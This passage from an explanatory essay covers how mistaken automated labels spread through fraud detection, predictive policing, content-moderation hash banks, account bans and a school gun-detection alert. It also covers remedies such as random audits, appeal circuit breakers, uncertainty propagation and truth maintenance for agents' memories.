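|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| Third | 3, 1 | 75% | A | 4, 1 |

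The officer will now choose district A 80% of the time, though it has no more crime than B. The first three finds will all be in the same district 50% of the time, compared with 25% if she chose by tossing a coin. In the long run, the share of visits to A settles at a random level, and from this starting point every level is equally likely. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will stay at 60% on average, so collecting more data doesn't tend to correct an old imbalance.

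If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. District B should then receive 52% of the visits. When B has 60% of the balls, the chance that the next find is in B is

(0.6 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62%

When B has 90% of the balls, the chance is 90.8%. The chance is always a little higher than B's share, so that share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

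Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because the police learn of them wherever the officer goes. In an example based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, one of two districts should get 56.7% of police visits. If the data include only crimes the officer finds, that district ends up with all the visits. If residents' reports count equally with the officer's finds, the paper's formula gives it about 60%, assuming residents report crime accurately in both districts. Banks similarly get reports from fraud victims, but benefit agencies get fewer, because no individual loses money when a parent fails to report a move abroad.

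The model keeps only a count for each district, so it is much simpler than a bank's fraud model, which uses many facts about each customer. It shows that a runaway feedback loop can occur even when every recorded crime is real, but it does not predict how quickly one would develop at a bank.

### Breaking the loop with random audits

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the prediction software unchanged. The more often the officer visits a district, the larger the share of her finds there that she leaves out of the training data. Suppose she makes 90 visits to A and 10 to B and finds crime on 10% of visits to each, which gives her nine finds in A and one in B. She keeps each find in A with a probability of 10% and each find in B with a probability of 90%, so an average of 0.9 finds remains from each district. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing program,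 the correction brought the program's predictions close to the true ratio of crime rates, though they remained noisy.

However, reweighting works only if every district has some chance of a visit. A bank that never investigates accounts below its cut-off finds no fraud there, so it has nothing to reweight. Random audits solve this by giving every account a chance of investigation, whatever its score.

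Suppose 100,000 accounts fall below the cut-off. Investigators check 1,000 of them at random and find five mules, which suggests that the bank missed about 500. Because the sample contains so few mules, the true number could plausibly range from about 160 to 1,170. The bank still gets an estimate of how many mules it is missing and some examples to train the next model.

HMRC's pilot could have provided such an estimate because it started with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but staff investigated only those the travel data matched. The pilot therefore measured how often a match was right, but not how many parents had moved abroad without producing a match.

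The US Internal Revenue Service audits some returns at random for research, as well as those it finds suspicious. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the agency, which does not record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They used the random audits to test other ways of choosing whom to audit among people who claim a tax credit for low earners. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. Records of suspicious returns alone could not have shown this, because they contain no outcomes for people the agency had passed over.

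The main objection to random audits is their cost, since most will find nothing. A bank can reduce this cost by checking, say, one in ten accounts just below the cut-off and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total number of mules, it then counts each one found in the first group as ten and each one in the second as 1,000. This puts most of the effort where missed cases are likely, but one mule found in the second group can change the estimate greatly. An audit also intrudes on innocent people, though much less if the bank leaves the account open while it checks.

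AI agents reportedly shorten investigations at FNBO, and time saved this way could make random audits more practical. If a bank uses all of that time to review more high-scoring alerts, it will collect more labels of the kind it already has. It could use some of the time to check accounts the model has cleared. The agents' errors could also enter the training data. If a language model's persuasive but mistaken explanation leads OCBC's analysts to confirm an alert, a model trained on their verdicts will learn that mistake.

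## Content moderation: one decision copied to many posts and accounts

A bank or benefits office usually makes a new inference about each customer, even when it starts from an old label. Social media companies often skip that step. Once a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, software can remove every copy it finds without anyone looking at the posts that contain it. A company may then extend the decision from the image to the person who posted it, and then to other accounts that seem connected to that person.

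### How a fingerprint replaces a judgement

The process starts when a reviewer rules that an image is forbidden. A program converts the image into a *hash*, a string of data that serves as its fingerprint, and stores the hash in a *match bank*. Another program calculates the hash of each new upload and compares it with those in the bank. If it finds a match, it relies on the first reviewer's ruling and takes whatever action the company has chosen for that bank, such as deleting the post or covering it with a warning.

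Some programs detect only exact copies of an image. They compare hashes that change completely if a single pixel changes, so two different images almost never match, but anyone can escape detection by cropping the picture. Similarity matching is harder to evade. PDQ, a method that Meta released in 2019, shrinks an image, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records the result as 256 ones and zeros. Unrelated photos differ in about 128 of these positions, while a resized copy differs in only a few. Meta suggests treating two images as the same if they differ in 31 or fewer. A higher limit would catch more altered copies, but also more pictures that merely look alike.

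Neither kind of hash covers the caption, the date or the person posting. An armed group's recruiter and a journalist reporting on the group may post the same photograph, and the program can't tell the two posts apart.

Matching is fast and works on a large scale. Facebook said in 2021 that copies of six videos had made up more than half of the child exploitation material it reported over two months of 2020. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. Matching also spares reviewers from watching the same abuse repeatedly. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

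### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with words that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of images linked to criminal organisations. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, traces the removal to a human reviewer who had added the image to the bank by mistake.

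Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered a bank of this kind. As with the two fraud tests, this check works best if the reviewers' errors are independent, but a picture that looks like a gang emblem at first glance could easily mislead both.

The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal for a different reason, incitement to violence. It later accepted that both reasons were wrong. Meta's banks can also contain guidance for reviewers assessing a matching image, so an appeal isn't necessarily a *blind re-check*, a second judgement made without seeing the first.

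Of 215 appeals against removals of the same cartoon, 210 succeeded. Each successful appeal restored only that post, and the cartoon's hash stayed in the bank. The removals and successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta still had not reviewed the hash. It then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and reversed the penalties on users' accounts.

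Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. A total can indeed give a different impression from an error rate, because one wrong entry may match far more posts than a typical correct one. In this invented bank of 1,000 hashes, each correct hash matches ten posts, while the wrong one is a popular cartoon that matches 5,000:

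| | Bank entries | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 999 | 9,990 |
| Wrong | 1 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 67% |

An audit of this bank's entries would find almost no errors, even though a third of the posts it removed were harmless. The Board asked Meta to publish the error rates and the volume of content affected.

### What successful appeals reveal

Appeals can expose a wrong entry quickly. In the Michigan fraud cases, people who appealed may have had stronger cases than those who did not. Copies of one image differ much less than those cases did, so a successful appeal against one removal is evidence that the other removals were also wrong.

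Suppose one bank entry in 1,000 is wrong. Appeals against a wrong entry succeed 98% of the time, as they did for the cartoon, and appeals against a correct entry succeed 5% of the time. Each success then multiplies the odds that the entry is wrong by 0.98/0.05 = 19.6:

after two successful appeals and no failures: 1/999 × 19.6² = 0.38, a probability of 28%

after three: 1/999 × 19.6³ = 7.5, a probability of 88%

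At these rates, three successful appeals in a row would justify suspending an entry, and 210 of the 215 appeals over the cartoon succeeded. The calculation assumes that reviewers decide independently and that the posts are alike. If newspapers win three appeals over a propaganda video, the bank entry may be correct, but automatic deletion is the wrong response to some matches.

Appeals work less well for images that few people share. If one user in 100 appeals, 300 removals produce about three appeals. A wrongly banked cartoon that only 20 people posted might never attract attention.

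The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images with many successful appeals, limit how long a wrong entry can stay in a bank, and publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta agreed to adopt the first recommendation in part and work towards the second. It described an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matches after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can review them again. Some teams already had this feature, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Matching can also spread a correction as widely as a mistake, because teams move harmless images to "ignore" banks, which protect later copies from removal.

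Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the rates would give an incomplete picture because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, appeals did correct 210 removals, but only for people who complained.

### From the post to the person

When a company removes a post, it may also put a *strike* on the account. According to YouTube, a first strike stops the creator from posting for a week, a second stops them for two weeks, and a third within 90 days ends the channel. If software removes the same cartoon from three of a user's posts and the company counts each removal separately, the record shows three violations that all rest on one entry in the company's bank of forbidden images. The label "forbidden image" has then led to the label "repeat offender" on the user's account.

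Meta's strikes expire after a year, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta disables accounts that reach a certain number of strikes, but one violation can be enough for some offences, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

An account's history can help reviewers recognise real danger. In the 2026 case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had many strikes and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to close the account permanently because of the threats, and thought the user's record supported it. But Meta had been too slow, reviewing the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

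Meta also closed the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans, often for alleged child sexual exploitation, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July Instagram apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time.

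Meta didn't tell the people in these cases which post had broken the rules, so they had nothing specific to dispute. In June it acknowledged that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It did not comment on users' claims that AI was both banning people and handling their appeals. We can't tell from the number of complaints how common the mistakes were, because users who broke the rules may also complain and wrongly banned users may give up.

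Sometimes the account's owner did not post the material. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Athenia Rodney, who lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. The targeting officers in Gaza described a similar error, in which a phone's history counted against whoever was carrying it.

Even if the image is illegal and the account's owner did post it, that doesn't establish a motive. In 2021 Facebook examined 150 accounts that it had reported for child exploitation material and estimated that more than three-quarters of the users had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared the images out of outrage or as a tasteless joke.

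### Accounts closed by association

In July 2025 Meta announced that it had removed about 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised behaviour towards children, and another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to them. That is an average of 3.7 linked accounts for each original one. Many of these probably belonged to the same offenders, who could otherwise have carried on under another name. But if the original label is wrong, closing the linked accounts can repeat the mistake. If 1% of the original labels were wrong, and those accounts had the average number of links, Meta would have wrongly closed 1,350 accounts and another 5,000 linked to them.

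*Family regains Facebook, Instagram accounts after mistaken suspension* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2025) describes a Pennsylvania family that lost five accounts this way. Meta flagged the account of Macie Hartman, who sold home-made bracelets, and also closed her mother's. Her mother had linked the accounts to use parental controls. Meta rejected her appeal, then restored the accounts after a television station asked about them. Meta said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in wrong enforcement.

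YouTube also extends bans to other accounts. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, people who lose a channel may not use, own or create another. The ban also covers any channel in which they appear repeatedly or prominently. To apply this rule, YouTube has to infer that two channels involve the same person.

In November 2025, YouTube seems to have wrongly inferred that unrelated channels were linked. It terminated the channel of Enderman, who makes videos about Windows and had more than 350,000 subscribers, along with a second channel he ran. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that YouTube's email said the second channel was linked to one it had closed for copyright strikes. The closed channel was Japanese, and Enderman said he had nothing to do with it. YouTube also terminated the channel of Scrachit Gaming, which had about 400,000 subscribers, over a supposed link to the same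 Japanese channel. The strikes against the Japanese channel may have been correct, in which case the only error was the link.

YouTube restored the channels. Enderman blamed the closures on a decision by AI alone, while YouTube denied that automation was responsible, according to It's FOSS's *YouTube’s AI is Breaking the Creator Ecosystem*. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* took the quick restoration as a sign of an automatic error, but could not tell whether a person had reviewed the channel first. The trade site PPC Land reported that YouTube uses both automation and people to find and close related channels. Enderman and YouTube could both be partly right if an employee approved a link between channels that software had suggested, much as HMRC staff manually stopped payments based on travel-data matches.

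YouTube also said it had found no bugs and had upheld the vast majority of terminations after reviewing hundreds of complaints. Those terminations could still be wrong, because a reviewer who sees only the supposed link has no new evidence. According to PPC Land, creators reported that their appeals were rejected within minutes, although YouTube said that people review them.

Decisions in a creator's favour may not last as long as labels do. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes Chase Car, an electric car news channel. Its owner says that an automated system cut off the channel's advertising income, a human reviewer then cleared the channel, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later.

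A mistaken ban can also lead people to break a rule they would otherwise have followed. Some users told the Oversight Board that after losing their accounts, they had opened new ones to pay for Meta's customer support. Meta then closed the new accounts because it doesn't allow banned users to return.

### Sharing fingerprints between companies

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist material. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook added hashes of more than 800 versions of the video. A company that receives a hash can't reconstruct the image from it, so it can inspect the image only when one of its own users posts a match. If software deletes every match automatically, nobody at the company may ever look at the image.

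The checks vary between databases. GIFCT's members add material they think fits common definitions, and each company decides what to do with a match. Digital-rights groups have long asked for independent audits because outsiders can't examine the material behind the hashes. In a comment on the cartoon case, CDT (2022), an American digital-rights group, said it was unclear whether Meta's own bank included GIFCT's hashes. If a company copies a shared hash into its own bank, matches in both banks are only one piece of evidence.

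Databases of child abuse images have stricter checks. Trained analysts at the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation examine material before adding its hash to their lists. An outside audit that NCMEC commissioned confirmed that 99.99% of the files it examined were child sexual abuse material. The audit measured the accuracy of the entries, not how often similarity matching flags a harmless picture or how often a company closes the wrong person's account.

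Companies also share information about people through Lantern, a programme that an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023. They pass on signals such as email addresses and usernames connected to child exploitation. The Tech Coalition describes these signals as clues, not proof, and expects companies to investigate before acting. Investigation is especially important for an email address because, unlike an abuse image, which is illegal in itself, an address only identifies someone whom another company suspected.

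In its 2026 decision, the Oversight Board proposed that companies share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This could protect people, since the user who had threatened the journalist kept posting on other companies' platforms. But if one company wrongly labelled someone, that person could lose accounts everywhere and have to dispute the decision with each company separately, as the woman whom Halifax had marked as a fraudster had to.

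### When a language model reviews the case

Constantin reports that in March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and that it later laid off people who had done that work. A spokesman said the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations. He also said Meta's older tools had made all five bans the New York Times had asked about.

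An AI system can wrongly ban fewer people than human staff do and still leave more wrongful bans in place after appeals. In a hypothetical example, human staff wrongly ban 100 people and independent reviewers reverse 80 of those bans, so 20 remain. An AI system wrongly bans only 87 people, but if a similar model handles the appeals and reverses half of the bans, more than 40 remain.

In October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that critics accuse Meta of censorship because its bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. Without clear reasons for the bans, outsiders can't easily tell whether they result from bias or from a mistake that software has copied across posts or accounts.

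A model that handles appeals may also see the original verdict, which could anchor its judgement. In another part of their study, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight models 20 texts of moderate to good quality, along with a random low score from a supposed earlier review. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the texts 22 percentage points less often when shown the score, and GPT-4.1 accepted them 14 points less often, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. In a closer test of GPT-4.1, the presence of an earlier review had a much larger effect than how low its score was. The word "removed" in an account's record might therefore be enough to influence such a model. However, the study used summaries, stories, answers and code reviews, not suspected violations.

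*Judged in Company* (2026) reports that when a language model judges several items in one prompt, its verdict on each depends on the others. A model that reviews an account's last 20 posts together might judge a harmless photo more harshly because of the posts around it. That context is sometimes useful, since a bullseye directed at a woman is more alarming after months of abuse aimed at her. A list of strikes is less useful because it records earlier conclusions without the posts behind them, and some strikes may come from a wrong bank entry.

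### Which decisions are safe to copy

Copying a decision is easiest to justify when no caption or purpose could make the image acceptable. Known child sexual abuse images are the clearest example, and every new copy can harm the victim again. Sexual images made or shared without consent are similar, because a new caption doesn't supply consent. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024) describes an explicit AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta's system automatically closed both the report and an appeal. Meta removed the post and added the image to a match bank only after the Oversight Board took the case. Adding it sooner could have spared the woman further copies.

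This argument applies only to images that someone has already judged correctly. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after software flagged photos he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. The photos were new, so the software had to infer what they showed, and it had no information about why he had taken them.

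Whether a post is satire, news or counter-speech, which repeats hateful material to oppose it, depends on context that a hash doesn't record. Terrorist propaganda is harder to classify because human rights investigators and journalists may use the same footage as evidence. A company could send matching posts to reviewers instead of deleting them, but this would be slower and would expose staff to more violent material. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video would have taken 12,500 hours. In an emergency of that size, a company can reasonably delete every match first and restore news reports afterwards, provided that people decide the appeals instead of leaving them to automated matching.

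## Passing on doubt and evidence so that a label can be withdrawn

Meta could restore the remaining posts of the Colombian police cartoon because every removal traced back to one hash. Ana's bank can't trace the effects of its label this way. If it learns about the rent, it can delete "mule" from her record, but her flatmates' records don't mention her, and the agent's report to the authorities gives no reason for the label. A bank can make its labels easier to correct by keeping several possible answers until more evidence arrives, or by storing the reasons for each label so that a program can find everything that depends on a reason that turns out to be wrong.

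### Handing on several possible answers

In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed a remedy for cascading errors that treats the chain of programs as a set of linked probabilities. Normally, each program passes on its best label. In their method, it draws a label at random, with a chance equal to that label's probability, and the next program does the same with what it receives. The computer runs the chain many times and selects the most frequent final answer.

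Suppose one program at Ana's bank tries to explain her transfers and gives "mule" 60% and "rent collector" 40%. Another program then works out who receives the money. If it starts from "mule", it gives "recruiter" 60% and "landlord" 40%. If it starts from "rent collector", it gives "landlord" 95%. An ordinary pipeline would pass on "mule" and report a recruiter. A thousand sampled runs would give, on average:

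| Label for Ana | Label for the recipient | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mule | Recruiter | 360 |
| Mule | Landlord | 240 |
| Rent collector | Landlord | 380 |
| Rent collector | Recruiter | 20 |

"Landlord" wins by 620 to 380, and the most common chain begins with "rent collector", which was only the second-best label for Ana.

Her own label hasn't changed yet, since 600 of the runs still begin with "mule". To revise it, the bank has to weight each run by how well its label for Ana predicts any new evidence. Suppose the property register shows that the recipient owns Ana's flat, and that this would be true of 90% of rent collectors with transfers like hers but only 10% of mules. The odds that she is a mule become

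0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.17, a probability of 14%

A program that had received only the word "mule" would have had no 40% to build on.

Finkel and her co-authors tested their method on working out who did what to whom in a sentence and on judging whether one text follows from another. Results improved on both tasks, though not dramatically. The method runs every program many times, which takes little computation for a small word-labelling program but a lot for a team of agents.

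Recent methods for agents try to avoid that burden or put it to better use. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two, SAUP and UProp. SAUP tracks an agent's uncertainty at each step and weights it by the situation, while UProp separates uncertainty that arises at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. The separation matters because, as *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) points out, an output can look confident and still be unreliable because of what came before it. For example, the agent that wrote "a known mule" may have been fully confident in that sentence.

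A score for inherited doubt still leaves something out. An agent that receives "mule, 60%" knows to be careful but not what else Ana might be. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, therefore hand on a list of candidate answers with a weight for each, along with numbers taken from the model's internal state. One version of their update mixes the inherited weights with weights based on new evidence:

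new weight = (1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence

A trained component sets α, a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and the method then adjusts individual candidates. If Ana's inherited weight for "mule" is 60%, the new evidence alone suggests 10%, and α is 0.5, the mixture gives 35%.

Shi and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The receiving model got the candidates and some further evidence, but not the material behind the original answer. LProp gave better answers than four rival methods in all eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.83 with Qwen, against 0.79 for the best rival.

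However, the list of candidates is fixed at the start. If the first agent didn't list "rent collector", later evidence can at most shift weight to an "other" category. That might be enough to stop a freeze, but somebody would still have to work out what Ana was doing.

### When the number is wrong, or nobody uses it

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that even if every step is calibrated, meaning that it reports its doubt accurately, the chain as a whole may not be, because errors at different steps are related. Suppose each of ten steps is right in 90% of cases and reports exactly that. The same ten reports are compatible with very different accuracy for the whole chain, depending on how the errors overlap. If the same tenth of cases goes wrong at every step, the chain is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it is right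 35% of the time, and if each step fails on a different tenth of cases, it is never right.

Agents' reports of their own confidence are often unreliable even before they are passed on. Lin and colleagues followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some overconfidence appeared only late in a run, and averaging over all steps hid it.

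The comparison by Shi and colleagues includes a method called AUQ, which stores an agent's stated confidence and its explanation in memory. They measured how often each method rated a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. On the yes-or-no questions, AUQ scored 70% with Qwen but 42% with Mistral, which means that with Mistral it was slightly more likely to rate the right answer as the more doubtful one. A bank that switched models but kept its old rule for interpreting the confidence figure could do worse than if it ignored the figure.

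People do ignore such figures, and even plainer warnings. The face recognition report that led Detroit police to Robert Williams carried a notice that it was an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest, but officers arrested him after only a photo line-up.

Part of the problem is that passing on a doubt helps only if the recipient can act on it. A bank clerk who can only freeze an account or leave it open may well respond to a 60% score and a 95% score in the same way. The Thai banks' later policy of suspending only the suspect sum gives staff a reasonable response to a middling score.

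### Keeping the reasons attached

In the 1970s Jon Doyle developed the *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the justifications for another program's beliefs. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) explains that these records let the system update its beliefs when someone retracts a hypothesis, and trace which assumptions support a given belief. In the better-known 1979 version, a justification can list beliefs that must be absent as well as beliefs that must hold, so one reason for a label can be that no innocent explanation is on file.

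Here is how such a system might store part of Ana's case, with two of her flatmates named Ben and Carla:

| Belief | What it rests on | After the bank files Ana's tenancy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana forwards money within the hour | Transaction records | Stands |
| Ana is a mule | She forwards money within the hour, and no innocent explanation is on file | Falls |
| Ben is linked to a mule | Ana is a mule, and Ben shares her address | Falls |
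| Carla is under suspicion | Either Ana is a mule and Carla shares her address, or a fraud victim reported paying Carla | Stands, on the victim's report alone |

The system follows the links and removes any label that has lost its only support, but keeps those that still have other support, so nobody has to remember that Ben's label came from Ana's.

It also has to handle circular support. Suppose the linking program later uses Ben's label as a further reason to suspect Ana. The two labels now support each other, and a program that checked only whether each label had some support would keep both after the tenancy agreement arrived. Doyle's system guards against this data incest by accepting only support that leads back to something outside the circle, such as a transaction record.

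Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based version stores each belief with every set of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Carla's record would hold two sets, one built on Ana's label and one on the victim's report. An investigator could then see what would follow if the victim were mistaken, without first withdrawing the report. The drawback is that this can take a lot of storage, because the number of possible sets doubles with every new assumption, and 20 assumptions allow more than a million.

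Neither system checks whether the reasons are good. Doyle later corrected the impression that his program kept beliefs consistent in any important sense. It only kept them acceptable given the recorded justifications. If the bank's rule is that fast, unexplained transfers make someone a money mule, a truth maintenance system will apply that label to every rent collector who moves money quickly and hasn't sent in a tenancy agreement to explain it.

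### Truth maintenance for agents' memories

The idea has returned because agents now keep notes for months. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated agents that publish software and remember which items have passed a security check. In one example, an agent notes that a library has passed. The library uses a model signed with a digital key. Twenty-two sessions later, a user happens to mention that the key has been revoked. The agent's note was true when written, and the user's remark doesn't mention the library.

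When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because of something they depended on. The share rose from 55% when the failure was one link away to 71% when it was three or more links away. Even when the agent could read its entire memory and the note-writing model could read the entire store, the agent still published 25% of the unsafe items. The analyst's unlinked note about the school in Minab failed for much the same reason.

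The researchers' system, Tether, adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact items the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links and marks a verdict "unsettled" if anything the verdict depends on has failed. With Tether, the agent published only 0.3% of the unsafe items and made 37% fewer checks than rechecking everything would have taken. Discarding every verdict after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. The lineage graph tested on agent frameworks uses similar links to screen new messages, whereas Tether uses them to withdraw old conclusions.

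"Unsettled" would also be the right word for Ben. Losing the reason to suspect him isn't evidence that he is innocent, and a bank that wrote "cleared" in his record would be making a new, unsupported inference.

When Wang and colleagues showed the agent the records behind each verdict and left it to follow the links and work out the consequences itself, it published 2.6% of the unsafe items, about nine times as many as when the program did this.

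#### Why the reasons are hard to record

Those results depend on the reasons being easy to find. In the main tests, users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for the check. Tether's failure rate rose to 9.4% when that information came in an earlier session and to 22.1% when it came in a later one. Missing links explain nearly all of this increase. In these tests, the agent published 40 of the 81 unsafe items with a missing link and one of the 370 whose chain of links was complete. With a weaker model, which missed more links and more news of failures, the rate rose to 30% even in the easier setting.

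It is even harder to tell what a label depends on in a fraud investigation, where an agent may read 40 transactions, a customer profile and an old note, then write one paragraph of reasoning. Software can log everything the agent read, but *MemShift* (2026) notes that such a log only approximates what a conclusion depends on. If the bank treats all 42 records as supports, a corrected postcode in the profile will put the label in doubt. If it lists only what the paragraph cites, it will miss anything that influenced the model without appearing in the text. The citations can also be wrong, as when OCBC's language models overstated how much a factor had contributed to a score. According to *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), wrong judgments about dependencies cause "missed or unnecessary revisions".

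In the benchmark for *PACMI* (2026), annotators supply the links, and the paper leaves extracting them from ordinary text to future work. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model to propose pairs in which a later observation might undermine an earlier statement, then runs a separate check on each pair. For instance, a change of destination undermines a hotel recommendation, but a chat about trains doesn't. This design doesn't guarantee that the models will find every hidden dependency.

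A language model may not reconsider correctly when told that a reason no longer holds. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open models on a very easy task: choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models first chose correctly. The priority was then withdrawn. When another candidate should then have won, the models were right 93.1% of the time. When their first choice also had the highest score, and so should have stayed the winner, they were right only 46.7% of the time.

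When a reason was withdrawn, the models tended to drop the conclusion too, even if other evidence still supported it. Brief written reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, while instructions to review the remaining evidence added about three percentage points on average across four tasks. If a model like these reviewed Carla's file after the bank had cleared Ana, it might overlook the fraud victim's report and clear Carla too. These were open models of modest size, so stronger ones may do better, but the table of supports gives the right answer without any model.

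### The alert that officials had already cancelled

A system can't withdraw a label from copies it has lost track of, like those of the Dutch fraud list, or from recipients it doesn't know about, like the loan team's script at Ana's bank. A withdrawal can also fail when the sender knows every recipient and acts within two minutes, as happened at a school in Maryland.

On 20 October 2025 a student, Taki Allen, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Software made by the company Omnilert, which searches camera footage for guns, flagged him. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek article, gives the same times as Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

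| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

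Police drew their guns on the students. Four of the students filed a lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that officers also made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

The alert had gone to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The principal opened a link in a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the message only after speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

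The principal was supposed to receive alerts for information only, but nothing prevented the principal from making a phone call. The call turned a cancelled Omnilert alert into a new report of an armed person, and the cancellation applied only to the alert. A member of the police department had helped cancel the alert, but the officers on the road were working from the new report.

The large number of recipients made a failure more likely. Suppose each of 15 people has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them notice is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, compared with 77% for five people. One person missing the message can be enough to bring the police. The inspector general advised the school system to review how many people receive alerts and to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

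People disagree about who was at fault. Omnilert says its system worked as designed by spotting a possible threat and passing it on for human review. School officials said the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled, and the lawsuit blames the principal for failing to acknowledge the cancellation. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the students also accuse school officials of using the technology with no protocols to protect against false alerts. The inspector general found that weak school procedures let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible live threats.

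The lawsuit also alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. Fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools over two years required a call to the police. Matthews cautions that the rest weren't all errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. The first mistake was still the smaller one, because three people had corrected it 17 minutes before the police arrived.

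Once someone has acted on a label, withdrawing it undoes little. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that he was in therapy. At Ana's bank, lifting the freeze won't reverse the landlord's bounced mortgage payment or the resulting fee. A bank could record its actions the same way it records its beliefs, listing "account frozen" and "report sent" among the entries that depend on "Ana is a mule". When the label is withdrawn, staff would have a list of what to reverse, retract or pay for.

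### Laws on passing on a correction

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data, such as a label attached to a person, must tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients are. Under Article 18, people who contest the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, and the organisation must tell recipients about the restriction too.

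A corrected label can return when an upstream source sends it again. A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus to remove his number from its directories, and Proximus did so. A routine update from his own phone company, Telenet, then put the number back. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company in Proximus's position must tell the firm that supplied the data about such a request, as well as the firms that received the data.

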